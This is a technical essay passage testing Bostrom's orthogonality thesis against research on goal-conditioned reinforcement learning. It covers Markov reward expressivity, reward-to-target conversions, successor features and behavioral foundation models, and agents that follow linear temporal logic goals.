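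It is also unclear whether a set of policies is a goal at all. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) objects that if a goal is just a way of behaving, an agent needs intelligence only to carry it out. Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, by contrast, needs intelligence to figure out how to behave. This seems to me a good reason to discount most of the random sets. The objection doesn't apply to the button task, because "use a different color from last time" describes a result that someone might want, and an agent could need a lot of ingenuity to achieve it in a harder environment.

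### Several objectives, risk and the ability to turn back

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, looked at tasks that are easier to recognize as goals. They point out that if a task is to follow one policy that always takes the same action in the same state, some Markov reward can express it. But training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy, so a useful reward also has to rank the flawed ones correctly. They therefore ask instead whether a reward can reproduce a whole ranking of policies.

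For tasks with several objectives, they proved that a Markov reward can do this only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum. Suppose a doctor divides time between two patients, and the possible plans give them benefits of (10, 0), (0, 10) or (4, 4). A doctor who judges each plan by the patient who does worse will prefer (4, 4). With equal weights, the totals are 10, 10 and 8. Shifting weight toward one patient raises the total of the plan that favors that patient, so no positive weights put (4, 4) first. The same theorem shows that, except in degenerate cases, a Markov reward can't express a ranking that puts one objective strictly ahead of another, or one that maximizes an objective once another has reached a minimum level.

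Attitudes to risk cause a different problem. Skalse and Abate give the example of someone who would take a guaranteed 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, even though the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists often model such caution by making each extra unit worth less than the one before. If an agent values the square root of its total winnings, the first unit adds 1 to its score and the second adds about 0.41. The right reward for a unit then depends on how much the agent already has, and a Markov reward can reflect that only if the state records it.

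Skalse and Abate call their last category modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. One example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". A designer who knows a building perfectly could mark all the dead ends and penalize the agent for entering them. But if someone then locks a door, the dead ends change and the old reward no longer expresses the task. Skalse and Abate proved that Markov rewards typically can't capture such tasks.

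*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 other ways to specify objectives. One is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment with finitely many states and actions, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. Some are close relatives of ordinary reward, such as maximizing the long-run average reward per step. Linear temporal logic is quite different, using formulas that contain words like "always" and "eventually" and are either true or false of a whole trajectory.

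These two methods are among five that each express some task the other four can't. A few very general methods can express every task that the methods ranked below them can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that no one can optimize them in practice. So designers who want a trainable agent currently have to give up some kinds of goals. This limits the goals that any single demonstration of orthogonality can cover, but a defender could use different methods for different goals, since Bostrom's thesis doesn't require one agent to pursue them all.

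### When a reward is enough

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which preferences a Markov reward can express. They start from preferences over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries that yield one history or another. Four of their five conditions are standard in economics:

- **Completeness:** the agent can compare any two lotteries, even if it is indifferent between them.
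- **Transitivity:** if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence:** if it prefers A to B, it still prefers A when both come with the same chance of getting C instead.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.

Judging a plan by whichever patient does worse on average violates independence. A plan that gives the first patient 10 and the second 0 is then as bad as the reverse, but a coin flip between the two plans is better than either because it gives each patient 5 on average. Putting one objective strictly ahead of another violates continuity, because no gain in the lesser objective can make up for even a tiny chance of losing the greater one.

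The fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, is new. Suppose an agent experiences some step t and then either history A or history B. Its preference between A and B must be γ(t) times as strong as it would be without t, where γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1. An earlier step can therefore weaken or erase a later preference, but never reverse it.

The five conditions hold exactly when the agent's preferences fit the formula

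u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

where h is the rest of the history, u measures how good a history is and r is a Markov reward. Bowling and colleagues also wrote the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Here the discount factor can vary from step to step, whereas most goal-conditioned agents use a constant one.

The button task fails because it breaks this condition. The designer prefers blue after a red press and red after a blue press, so the earlier step reverses the later preference. The square-root example breaks the condition less obviously. Going from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 4 each add 1 to the square root, but after an earlier gain of 1 they add about 0.41 and 0.82, so no single value of γ(t) can account for both changes.

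Preferences that satisfy the first four conditions but not the fifth can still have a reward. Bowling and colleagues define it as how much each new step improves the history so far. But calculating it may require remembering everything that has happened, which may be too much for a real agent. Simple goals need much less memory, and adding memory to the state often solves the problem. The button task needs one bit, to record the last color.

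A program with one bit of memory can alternate between two buttons perfectly, so the impossibility proof applies to one format for goals, not to what agents can pursue. This considerably weakens the critic's case against the orthogonality thesis itself. The case against the demonstration is still strong, because neither target states nor Markov rewards can express a task that takes only a few words to describe.

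### How much "more or less any goal" covers

Defenders can reply that nobody meant to include every mathematically possible preference. A thesis that did would be false, because Pruss (2015), in a blog post, constructed a preference that no possible agent has. Call a possible world together with an agent in it a situation, and let c be Pruss's own situation in the actual world. Pruss's construction ranks c against the situation of every other agent. If the agent prefers its own situation to c, the ranking puts c higher, and otherwise it puts the agent's situation higher. No other agent can have this ranking, because each one ranks c differently against its own situation. Pruss doesn't have it either, since it sorts all situations into just three levels and Pruss's actual preferences don't.

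*General purpose intelligence* likewise concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. One of Armstrong's examples is an agent whose goal is to prove the Gödel statement of a more intelligent version of itself. A reasoner can't prove its own Gödel statement, and becoming more intelligent would only give the agent a new one to prove. Bostrom's caveats also allow for exceptions.

This reply answers Pruss's ranking and most of the goals in the 302-digit count, but not the critic's better examples. Helping the worse-off patient and always being able to turn back are ordinary goals that can be stated in a sentence, so any reasonable reading of "more or less any" has to include them.

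A commenter on *General purpose intelligence* drew a more radical conclusion from the counting problem. If a goal is a ranking of world states, and there are infinitely many states, then there are uncountably many goals, too many for even an infinite list to include. But an infinite list could include every program, because each program is a finite string of symbols. Programs can therefore express only a vanishingly small minority of goals. The commenter suggested that defenders of the orthogonality thesis really believe an "Upscalability thesis": if an agent with goal G is possible, then a significantly more intelligent agent with goal G is also possible.

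Upscalability is a weaker claim than the orthogonality thesis because it covers only goals that some agent could have. It still supports the warning that matters to Bostrom, since it means that an agent can become smarter without giving up a bad goal. It also fits the evidence from goal-conditioned agents better. As training continues, the same network usually gets better at reaching the same target, which is a small example of upscaling. But the goals in these examples are still targets, and a critic can ask for the same evidence about trade-offs.

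Another comment in the same discussion suggested that a capable agent might have goal G but not keep it. If even slight changes to its values made it drift toward another goal, then producing an agent that keeps G would take deliberate effort. Armstrong replied that this question could wait until the basic argument was secure. Goal-conditioned agents provide no evidence either way, because their goals are set from outside and can't drift.

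### What the critic has to explain

The defender's other reply is that the critic must explain why competence would fail for untested goals, not just point them out. According to Armstrong's essay, someone who denies the thesis has to believe that, for at least one goal G, no efficient real-world algorithm could pursue G. A being with unlimited resources that wanted G would have to fail to design one, as would a highly motivated human society with a million years to try. Reinforcement learning would also have to be unable to train an agent to pursue G, and evolutionary pressure unable to produce one. These claims are very hard to believe when G is helping the worse-off of two patients.

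One commenter objected that these claims are strong for any particular goal, but that someone who denies the thesis needs them to be true of only one. If there were 1,000 goals, each with an independent 1 percent chance of being impossible, at least one would almost certainly be impossible. This argument counts against a thesis about every goal, but the orthogonality thesis is about "more or less any" goal, which allows for scattered exceptions. To contradict it, a critic needs what Armstrong calls incompleteness, meaning that no superintelligence designed by us could have goals from certain large categories.

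Armstrong's essay is less effective here because it argues mainly against convergence, the idea that all superintelligences designed by humans would have one of a small set of goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that convergence is a needlessly strong claim to argue against, and Armstrong admits that the same arguments are weaker against incompleteness.

Still, the critic needs some reason to think that trade-offs, or goals about whole histories, form such a category. Two possible reasons concern how researchers build goal-conditioned agents. A network whose goal input is a single target string can't take a trade-off as its goal. And hindsight relabeling requires a goal that the agent's result satisfies, but no result fully satisfies "as many paperclips as possible". These are good reasons to expect a particular agent to fail, but they don't suggest that every possible agent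 would.

Armstrong also offers a reason to expect success. An oracle is a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world, including what would happen if someone took a certain action. If an ordinary human-level AI with goal G were connected to an oracle, it could ask about each of its options and pick the one whose predicted outcome best serves G. The combined system would pursue G with superhuman skill. Anyone who thinks high intelligence is incompatible with G has to say which part of this system couldn't exist.

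The AI in this arrangement must be able to compare predicted outcomes, but it doesn't need a target state or a Markov reward. If the oracle describes whole histories, the AI can check whether the buttons alternate or how the worse-off patient fares. The argument therefore covers many goals that target states leave out, but it relies on a hypothetical oracle rather than on the agents that researchers have trained to reach targets.

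## Getting from target states to arbitrary rewards

A designer can rewrite any problem of maximizing a discounted Markov reward as the problem of reaching one target. Critics who find target states too narrow have to address this result, but it doesn't show that agents that reach target states can already pursue every goal such a reward can express, because the new target isn't a state of the original world. Better evidence comes from agents that get a new reward after training and act on it at once.

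### Rewriting a reward as a target

The proof comes from ICLR Blogposts' *Learning to Maximize Rewards via Reaching Goals* (2026), an article on the blog of a large machine learning conference. First, the designer rescales the rewards so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Then the designer adds two states that the agent can never leave, success and failure. When the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is now:

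- an ordinary state s′, with probability γ · p(s′ | s, a)
- success, with probability (1 − γ) · r(s, a)
- failure, with probability (1 − γ) · (1 − r(s, a))

Here p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of that move in the original environment, and r is the rescaled reward.

In effect, the game has a 1 − γ chance of ending at every step, and the reward at that step is the chance that it ends well. Take γ = 0.9, so that the chance of ending is 10 percent. A policy that earns a reward of 1 at the first step and 0 from then on succeeds only if the game ends immediately, so its chance of success is 0.1. A policy that earns 0.5 at every step succeeds with probability

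0.05 + 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.9² × 0.05 + … = 0.05 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.5

The discounted totals of these two policies are 1 and 5, ten times their chances of success. In general, the chance of success is (1 − γ) times the expected discounted total, so the same policy maximizes both.

This is exact only if the agent doesn't care how soon it succeeds. If training also discounts the target, the two discount factors multiply. With 0.9 for each, the agent acts as if the original discount factor were 0.81. It would take a reward of 0.6 now over a reward of 1 three steps later, because it values the later reward at 0.53. Under the original discount factor, the later reward is worth 0.73, so waiting is better.

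ICLR Blogposts tested the conversion on a grid of 48 squares with a cliff. The agent gets a reward of 0 for staying at the goal, −1 for being elsewhere and −100 for stepping onto the cliff. Ordinary Q-learning, which learns the value of each action from the reward, trained on 100,000 recorded steps in the original grid, while four goal-reaching methods trained on 100,000 steps in the converted one. Q-learning quickly reached the goal in 100 percent of attempts, and the goal-reaching methods struggled to match it. Hindsight relabeling didn't noticeably help, because nothing in the agent's ordinary experience can substitute for the success state.

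The article attributes the poor results to the extra randomness and to the lack of feedback before the game ends. The rescaling probably hurt too, because it turns rewards of −100, −1 and 0 into 0, 0.99 and 1. An agent that wanders safely forever then has a 99 percent chance of success. An agent that walks straight to the goal does less than one percentage point better, and it takes many attempts to detect a difference that small.

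In a second test, River Swim, the agent has to keep moving right along a chain of states, and its moves sometimes fail. It gets a reward of 1 at the far end and a distracting 0.005 for moving left anywhere else. Q-learning did better on short rivers, but the goal-reaching version matched or beat it on long ones. So the conversion doesn't always hurt performance, though the article finds no encouraging sign yet that it is a practical way to solve reward problems in general.

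### What the conversion proves

The conversion proves that reaching one target can be equivalent to maximizing any discounted Markov reward, provided the designer may change the environment. The transition probabilities then encode the trade-offs. For example, a doctor's view of how much pain a longer life is worth would determine how likely each treatment is to end the episode at the target. The conversion doesn't cover tasks that no Markov reward can express, such as pressing a different button in each room.

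It doesn't prove that existing goal-conditioned agents can pursue arbitrary rewards. A robot that can push a box to any spot on a table can't push it into the success state. Each reward also needs its own version of the environment, whereas goal-conditioned training normally assumes that changing the goal doesn't change the environment.

That second problem has a simple fix, which isn't in the article. To put K rewards into one environment, the designer adds K success states and lets the agent move to success state k with probability

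(1 − γ) · rₖ(s, a) / K

The rest of the 1 − γ goes to failure. No reward exceeds 1, so the K probabilities never add up to more than 1 − γ. The chance of reaching success state k is now 1/K of what it would be if reward k were the only reward. This scaling is the same for every policy, so the policy most likely to reach success state k still maximizes reward k. One goal-conditioned policy can therefore take k as its input and pursue any of the K goals in the same environment. The signal is weaker, though, because with 100 rewards even a perfect agent has at most a 1 in 100 chance of reaching the right success state on each attempt.

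The main limit is that the designer has to write down all K rewards before training starts. Matthews and colleagues likewise allow a goal to be any reward function, but their agent learns a fixed list of 512. To go further, a defender of the orthogonality thesis would want an agent that can pursue a reward nobody had thought of when it was trained.

### Reusing an agent that reaches targets

The obvious first attempt is to give a harder task to an agent trained to reach target states. *Learning Actionable Representations with Goal-Conditioned Policies* (Ghosh, Gupta and Levine, 2018) tried this with a simulated four-legged robot that had to reach a target while avoiding a dangerous region. The goal-conditioned policy had no input for the danger, so it would walk straight through the region and score −760.

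But what the policy had learned was still useful. Ghosh and colleagues used it to measure how different two states are, by comparing the actions it takes to reach each one. Two points on opposite sides of a wall may be close on a map, but they are far apart by this measure because the routes to them differ. They then trained a new policy whose input described the robot's state in terms of this measure. After 100 rounds of training, the new policy reliably solved the avoidance task, while the next best method reached the goal only 5 percent of the time.

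They also trained a second policy to choose targets for the first, which pursued each one for 50 steps before receiving the next. This worked for tasks such as visiting 50 rooms in a fixed order, where two standard methods without a goal-conditioned policy made no progress. In both experiments, though, the researchers had to train something new for the new task.

An agent that can only combine old skills may also miss the best behavior, as Klissarov and colleagues point out. Here is an invented example with two targets, L and R, and three actions:

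| Action | Chance of reaching L | Chance of reaching R | Chance of reaching either |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| b | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| c | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

An agent that has to reach L takes action a, an agent that has to reach R takes action b, and neither ever takes c. But c always achieves the goal "L or R", while a controller that can only order "go to L" or "go to R" achieves it 60 percent of the time.

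The agent may already know enough to do better. If it learned a value for every action, it rejected c because it estimated that c reaches L only half the time. It can add its estimates for L and R to find that c is best. It can also use these estimates when the targets differ in value. If L is worth 1 and R is worth 0.5, action a scores 0.6 and c scores 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. c is best whenever the less valuable target is worth more than a fifth as much as the other.

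### Successor features

*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) develops this idea into a general method. A designer describes each state with a list of numbers called features. For a given policy, the successor features of an action are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows the policy afterward. If a reward is a weighted sum of the features, the value of the action is the same weighted sum of its successor features:

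- **Reward:** r(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …
- **Value:** Q(s, a) = w₁ψ₁(s, a) + w₂ψ₂(s, a) + …

Here φ stands for the features, ψ for the successor features and w for the weights. Changing the reward changes only the weights, which *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* (2021) interprets as preferences for the features.

Suppose each state has its own feature, which is 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else. A target state is then a list of weights with a single 1 in it. In a world with ten states, "be in state 4" is

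(0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

and "be in state 4 or 7, but above all stay out of state 2" might be

(0, −5, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0)

Every reward that depends only on the current state is a list of this kind, so the ten targets can be combined to make any such reward. This makes target states look much less narrow.

However, predictions for different states can be added only if they assume the same policy, and the best policy for a sum of rewards may be unlike the best policy for any of them. This didn't matter in the three-action example because the agent acted only once. Now suppose those three actions are inside a room, and the agent first chooses between entering the room and taking a side door, which leads to L and R with probability 0.35 each. The policy for L enters the room and takes a, and the policy for R enters and takes b. Under either policy, the predicted probability of reaching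 L or R is 0.6 for the room and 0.7 for the side door. An agent that relies on these predictions takes the side door, although it could have reached L or R every time by entering the room and taking c.

Choosing the action that looks best under any of the stored policies is called generalized policy improvement. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) restates the guarantee that the result is at least as good as every stored policy. The agent at the side door gets 0.7 instead of 0.6, but it could have gotten 1, so knowing how to reach every target is not enough to pursue every reward well.

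### Learning the features as well

One way around this is to train the agent on many weightings, not just single targets, so that it also practices goals like "L or R". Another difficulty is that a realistic environment has far too many states for each to have its own feature. Forward-backward representations, the method behind several recent systems, address both problems.

The method trains two networks together. The forward network, F(s, a, z), summarizes where the agent is likely to go after taking action a in state s. The backward network, B(s′), summarizes s′ as a place to end up. Both outputs are lists of numbers, and their dot product (the sum of their item-by-item products) estimates how often the agent will visit s′, relative to how common s′ is in the training data. The input z is a list of numbers that represents the task. The policy takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z)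 · z, and training covers a wide range of z values without any reward from a designer.

After training, a user can turn either kind of goal into a z:

- **A reward:** take a sample of states and average r(s) · B(s) over them.
- **A target state g:** use B(g).

The rule for targets is a special case of the rule for rewards. If the reward is zero everywhere except at g, the average reduces to B(g) times a scaling factor that doesn't affect which actions are best.

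Researchers call this zero-shot reinforcement learning. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the agent first studies its environment without rewards, then has to produce a good policy for a new reward with no further learning or planning. The trained systems are called behavioral foundation models.

### Giving trained agents new rewards

*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) trains such a system to control a simulated human body and compares it, on 45 reward functions for various movements, with specialist agents trained from scratch for each reward. The single system earned 61 percent as much reward as the specialists on average, and a larger version earned 72 percent. Fifty people who watched clips of the smaller system and the specialists judged that the two completed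 the reward tasks about equally often.

The smaller system also reached 48 percent of a set of target poses, compared with 44 and 35 percent for two goal-conditioned agents built to reach targets. So although it accepts arbitrary rewards, it reached targets at least as well as agents that accept only targets. All three did far worse than agents trained separately for each pose, which reached 98 percent.

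Tirinzoni and colleagues used recordings of human movement to steer training toward humanlike behavior. The system performs poorly on rewards that require behavior very different from the recordings, such as moving around on the ground. It also senses only its own body, so it can't do tasks that involve objects. Its skill therefore depends on its goal, partly because the researchers chose to favor some behaviors over others.

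The same approach works on a physical robot. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BFM-Zero*, gave a humanoid robot rewards for walking at a certain speed, raising its wrists to a certain height, or sitting and crouching. A single trained model handled all of them. Adding two rewards together also worked, and made the robot walk backward with its arms raised. The real-world tests were demonstrations without success rates, but Li and colleagues did measure performance in simulation. They compared the deployable model with an idealized one that had full information about its body and trained under unvarying physical conditions:

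| Type of task | How much worse the deployable model did |
|---|---|
| Following a recorded motion | 2.5% |
| Reaching a target pose | 10.7% |
| Maximizing a reward | 25.9% |

Performance suffered most on rewards. The researchers suspect this is partly because the system uses a random sample of states to turn a reward into z. For one reward, a few of the samples led to very poor behavior.

*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang et al., 2026) examines this step. The usual method is linear regression, which picks the z that best reproduces the reward across the sampled states. If the reward is exactly a weighted sum of the learned features, the resulting policy is optimal in theory. Otherwise, the regression can fit the many unimportant states well and miss the few that matter. For example, if one state in 1,000 has a reward of 1 and the rest have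 0, predicting 0 everywhere gives an average squared error of only 0.001 but gives the agent no sign that there is a state to reach.

Tu and colleagues added a second objective that keeps high-reward states ranked above low-reward ones. On nine simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, this raised the average success rate from 31.1 to 39.1 percent for one set of features. A goal-conditioned agent that used the same features and received the goal directly averaged 37.7 percent, even though all nine tasks were about reaching a goal, which is what such an agent is designed to do. The networks were the same before and after the improvement, so some of the earlier failures came from translating the reward badly, not from a lack of skill.

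Other failures were harder to fix. In one maze, with images as input, the agent reached the goal no more than 0.1 percent of the time with any of the five sets of features. Adding features didn't reliably help. In another maze, going from 50 features to 500 cut the success rate under ordinary regression from 74.3 to 9.2 percent, though the new method still succeeded about 80 percent of the time.

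### Why one agent can't master every reward

Forward-backward representations can in theory handle any reward, as *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) shows that this requires each of the two networks to produce a list of at least as many numbers as there are state-action pairs. A grid of 48 squares with four actions would need 192 numbers, and a robot whose joints can move continuously would need infinitely many.

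With shorter lists, the error in the predicted value is arbitrarily large for some rewards. Suppose, for example, that there are two equally common states and B gives the single number 1 for both. A reward of +1 in one state and −1 in the other averages out to z = 0, the same as no reward at all, so the agent can't distinguish this goal from having no goal. Multiplying the reward by 1,000 makes the error 1,000 times larger, but z is still 0. The agent's inability to distinguish the two matters more than the size of the error, since scaling a reward doesn't change which policy is best.

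Zheng and colleagues also found that, in practice, the standard algorithm still hadn't settled on the right answer after 100,000 training steps in a test world with just three states and three actions. They attribute this to the predictions and the policy depending on each other. Their own version predicts only what happens under the behavior in the training data, then improves on that behavior once. It did 24 percent better on average across ten sets of tasks. But a single improvement may not be enough for rewards that call for very different behavior, and on one task, moving a cube to a target, their version scored 3, against 30 for the best method.

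These results count against the hope of building one agent of limited size that excels at every goal, but Bostrom's thesis allows a separate agent for each goal. Tirinzoni and colleagues trained such agents from scratch, using the same learning algorithm for every reward. The gap between 61 and 100 percent therefore reflects the performance lost by having one system ready for any reward.

The experiments also support the disputed step from target states to other goals, because the agents pursued rewards they hadn't received in training, including sums of several rewards. But they support it only for rewards that can be expressed in terms of the agent's features. For example, if the features describe only the agent's own body, no weights the user chooses will make it pursue paperclips.

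## Sequences, maintenance and avoidance

A reward that depends on the latest state and action suits many goals, but other goals concern what happens over time. A courier has to collect a parcel before delivering it, a thermostat has to keep a room warm, and a pilot must never hit a mountain. Agents that reach target states can handle the courier's goal with a small addition to the state. The other two goals are harder because there is no point at which they are complete.

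### Four goals in temporal logic

Computer scientists often write such goals in linear temporal logic. A formula combines simple statements about each state, such as "the robot is in the green zone", with operators about time, and applies to an infinite trajectory. In the table, F means "eventually", G means "always", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not".

| Goal | Formula | What a finite run can prove |
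|---|---|---|
| Eventually A | F A | Success, but not failure |
| A and then B | F (A ∧ F B) | Success, but not failure |
| Always A | G A | Failure, but not success |
| Never C | G ¬C | Failure, but not success |

An agent achieves "eventually A" once it reaches A, whatever it does next, and until then it may still succeed. It fails "always A" permanently if it is outside A for even one step, and however long it has stayed in A, it could still leave at the next step.

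"Always A" means the same as "never not-A", so maintenance and avoidance goals have the same logical form. They differ mostly in how many states they allow. An agent keeping a pole upright must hold it within a few of its possible positions, while an agent avoiding a fire on a grid can still enter most squares.

These words can also be combined. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) gives the examples of reaching the green zone and remaining there (F G green) and moving back and forth between blue and green forever (G F blue ∧ G F green). No finite run can show whether either goal has been met. The paper also uses "until", as in "stay out of blue until you reach yellow", which combines a target with a temporary prohibition.

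### Turning a sequence into a target

Take a grid of 25 cells and the goal "A and then B". The agent's cell doesn't tell it whether to head for A or for B, so the designer adds a memory with three values:

- **0:** the agent hasn't visited A
- **1:** it has visited A, but not B after that
- **2:** it has finished

A state now consists of a cell and a memory value, which makes 25 × 3 = 75 states. The agent has finished when it is in any of the 25 states with memory value 2. "A and then B" has become the goal of reaching a set of states, which goal-conditioned agents can already handle. (A similar memory of the last move would let a reward penalize turns in the "same direction" task.)

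A program can build a suitable memory for any formula in linear temporal logic, in the form of a Büchi automaton. This is a diagram of stages with arrows that show which events lead from one stage to another. Jackermeier and Abate's program just updates the current stage after each step, without ever listing all the combined states.

The memory can still get very large. Visiting ten places in a fixed order takes 11 memory values, but visiting them in any order takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024, because the agent must remember which ones it has visited. With that memory, the 25-cell grid has 25,600 states. Yalcinkaya, Lauffer and colleagues (2025) also point out, in *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, that adding memory to the state allows temporal goals in theory but scales badly.

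Designers therefore often split a sequence into separate targets and train a policy to reach one at a time. This can fail when there are several ways to reach a target. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reaches A by entering a room that locks behind it, and so can never get to B. In experiments by Serris and colleagues on navigation and pole balancing, agents told their next two targets usually learned more reliably and from less experience than agents told only the next one. An agent trained on the full 75-state version wouldn't need this help, because entering the room would lower its chance of finishing.

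### Goals that nothing completes

The same method handles "never C" by adding a memory of whether the agent has entered C, which gives the grid 50 states. The 25 in which it has entered C are failures. In the other 25, the agent could still enter C later, so there is no state it can reach that completes the goal.

A prohibition with a deadline, however, can be a target-state goal. For "avoid C for 100 steps", the memory can count the steps from 0 to 100, which takes 25 × 101 = 2,525 states plus one for failure. The target is any state in which the count has reached 100.

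An agent that knows how to reach C does not necessarily know how to avoid it, because the values it learned for reaching C assume that it will try to reach C. Suppose a path with firm footing runs along the edge of a cliff. One deliberate step would take the agent over the edge, so its value function for "reach the bottom of the cliff" is very high all along the path. If the agent minimized that value, it would stay far from the path, even though an agent that intends to stay on the path is safe there.

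Unending goals are also hard to learn with any guarantee. Yalcinkaya and colleagues cite a proof about when a learner is guaranteed, with high probability, to find a nearly optimal policy within a reasonable number of steps. For goals in linear temporal logic, this guarantee is possible only if the goal can be checked in a fixed number of steps. That rules out "never C" and also "eventually A" without a deadline, because an agent that hasn't reached A yet might still do so. Discounting makes such guarantees possible again. The proof limits only what can be guaranteed about learning in an unfamiliar environment, so it doesn't show that no agent could pursue these goals.

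### Ranking policies that will all fail

Suppose every available policy risks entering C. One has a 1 percent chance of entering it at each step, and another has a 10 percent chance. The first is better, but the goal "never C" doesn't rank it higher, because the chance of avoiding C for n steps is 0.99ⁿ for the first and 0.9ⁿ for the second, and both approach zero as n grows.

A designer can rank them by discounting. If p is the chance of surviving each step, discounted survival is

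(1 − γ)(1 + γp + γ²p² + …) = (1 − γ) / (1 − γp)

The factor 1 − γ sets the score of an agent that is certain to survive forever at 1. With γ at 0.99, the results are:

| Risk per step | Chance of surviving 100 steps | Chance of surviving forever | Discounted survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 37% | 0 | about 0.50 |
| 10% | about 0.003% | 0 | about 0.09 |

Other scores would also work. For example, the safer policy lasts 100 steps on average and the riskier one lasts 10.

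But discounted survival is a different goal from "never C", and the two can favor different choices. Suppose an agent can either cross a bridge, with a 40 percent chance of disaster, to a place where it will be safe forever, or stay where it is and face a 0.5 percent risk at every step. Only crossing gives it any chance of never entering C. Yet with γ at 0.99, crossing scores about 0.60 and staying scores about 0.67. With γ at 0.999, crossing still scores 0.60 but staying drops to 0.17. So whether the agent crosses depends on the discount factor the designer chooses.

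Jackermeier and Abate discuss a similar problem in training, where the usual reward is 1 for each visit to an "accepting" stage of the automaton. A trajectory achieves the goal if it visits such stages infinitely often. In their example, one action always succeeds but collects a reward only every other step, while the other collects a reward at every step but has a 1 percent chance of getting stuck forever. With γ at 0.99, the safe action is worth about 50 and the risky one 99, so the agent chooses the risky one. They describe a fix called eventual discounting, which discounts each visit to an accepting stage but not the steps in between, and this makes the safe action worth more. However, an agent trained this way has no incentive to reach accepting stages quickly, so they used ordinary discounting for their own system, even though it might not maximize the chance of success.

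### How relabeling can reward rule-breaking

Hindsight relabeling made it easy for agents to learn to reach target states, but it can work against restrictions. If an agent takes a forbidden shortcut and ends up at X, relabeling treats the attempt as a good example of reaching X.

*Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this problem. An agent had to travel between two opposite corners of an open square, passing through the top-left corner in one direction and the bottom-right in the other. It could therefore head straight for its destination only after making the detour. The researchers discarded relabeled examples that skipped the required corner and trained the agent to treat the whole rule-breaking trip as a failure. It learned to follow the rule more reliably than agents trained with two standard methods that used relabeling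 and lowered the reward for every step of a rule-breaking trip.

They also put a danger zone in the middle of a similar square and trained the agent to predict failure for any action that would enter it. In tests without an outside safeguard, nearly all versions of the agent still reached their targets accurately and stayed out of the zone's core. So an agent can learn a restriction along with its targets, but it needs examples of failure. Plain relabeling removes these by turning failures into successes. Zhang and colleagues didn't attempt full temporal logic.

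### Following formulas the agent has never seen

Several recent systems take a formula as their goal and try to satisfy it without further training. DeepLTL converts the formula into an automaton and searches for routes through it that satisfy the formula. It turns each route into a sequence of steps, each specifying what to reach and what to avoid on the way. DeepLTL then uses the policy's value function to pick the most promising route and gives that route's sequence to the policy as input.

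Jackermeier and Abate didn't train DeepLTL on complete formulas. They gave it random sequences of things to reach and avoid, starting with easy ones, with a reward of 1 for finishing and −1 for touching something forbidden. Then they tested it on 16 complicated finite tasks in three environments:

- **LetterWorld:** a 7 × 7 grid with 12 different letters, each in two places
- **ZoneEnv:** a simulated robot that senses and drives between colored zones
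- **FlatWorld:** a plane with overlapping colored regions

DeepLTL succeeded between 86 and 100 percent of the time on every task. The success rate of LTL2Action, an older system that feeds the structure of the whole formula into a network, ranged from 7 to 100 percent.

Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues explain why LTL2Action can't learn unending goals. After each step, LTL2Action rewrites the formula to leave only what remains to be done, so "A and then B" becomes "eventually B" once the agent has visited A. The agent gets its reward when nothing remains. But "always A" is still "always A" after any number of successful steps, so the reward never comes. DeepLTL avoids this problem by looking for loops in the automaton that the agent can repeat forever.

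Yalcinkaya and colleagues give the policy the automaton itself, converted into a list of numbers. The goal changes as the agent acts, since each relevant event moves the automaton to a new stage. They trained the conversion on automata with up to 10 stages, and it still gave different tasks different lists when tested on samples with 11 to 20 stages. This shows that the policy would receive the information it needs about a larger task, but it doesn't show that the policy could carry out the task. These automata are also limited to finite tasks.

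*One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) takes a simpler approach with a system called GenZ-LTL. It trains on single steps, such as "reach blue without touching green", and at test time it works through a formula one step at a time. It treats the prohibition as a hard constraint rather than a penalty to weigh against the reward, using a second learned value function that predicts the worst violation ahead. If a step takes too long, the agent switches to another way of satisfying the formula.

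Guo and colleagues compared it with four other systems, including DeepLTL and an earlier automaton-based system from Yalcinkaya's group called RAD-embeddings. These are the results in ZoneEnv, for four of the hardest finite tasks and for three unending tasks that all included a "never":

| System | Success on finite tasks | Violations on finite tasks | Violations on unending tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
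| GenZ-LTL | 98% | 1% | 3–7% |
| DeepLTL | 87% | 3% | 13–39% |
| GCRL-LTL | 70% | 9% | 14–40% |
| RAD-embeddings | 70% | 0% | not applicable |

In 30 percent of attempts, RAD-embeddings broke no rule but still failed to complete the task. On unending tasks, DeepLTL instead failed by breaking rules. One such task required it to keep returning to blue and green without ever entering yellow or magenta, and it broke that rule in 39 percent of attempts. GenZ-LTL broke it in 7 percent.

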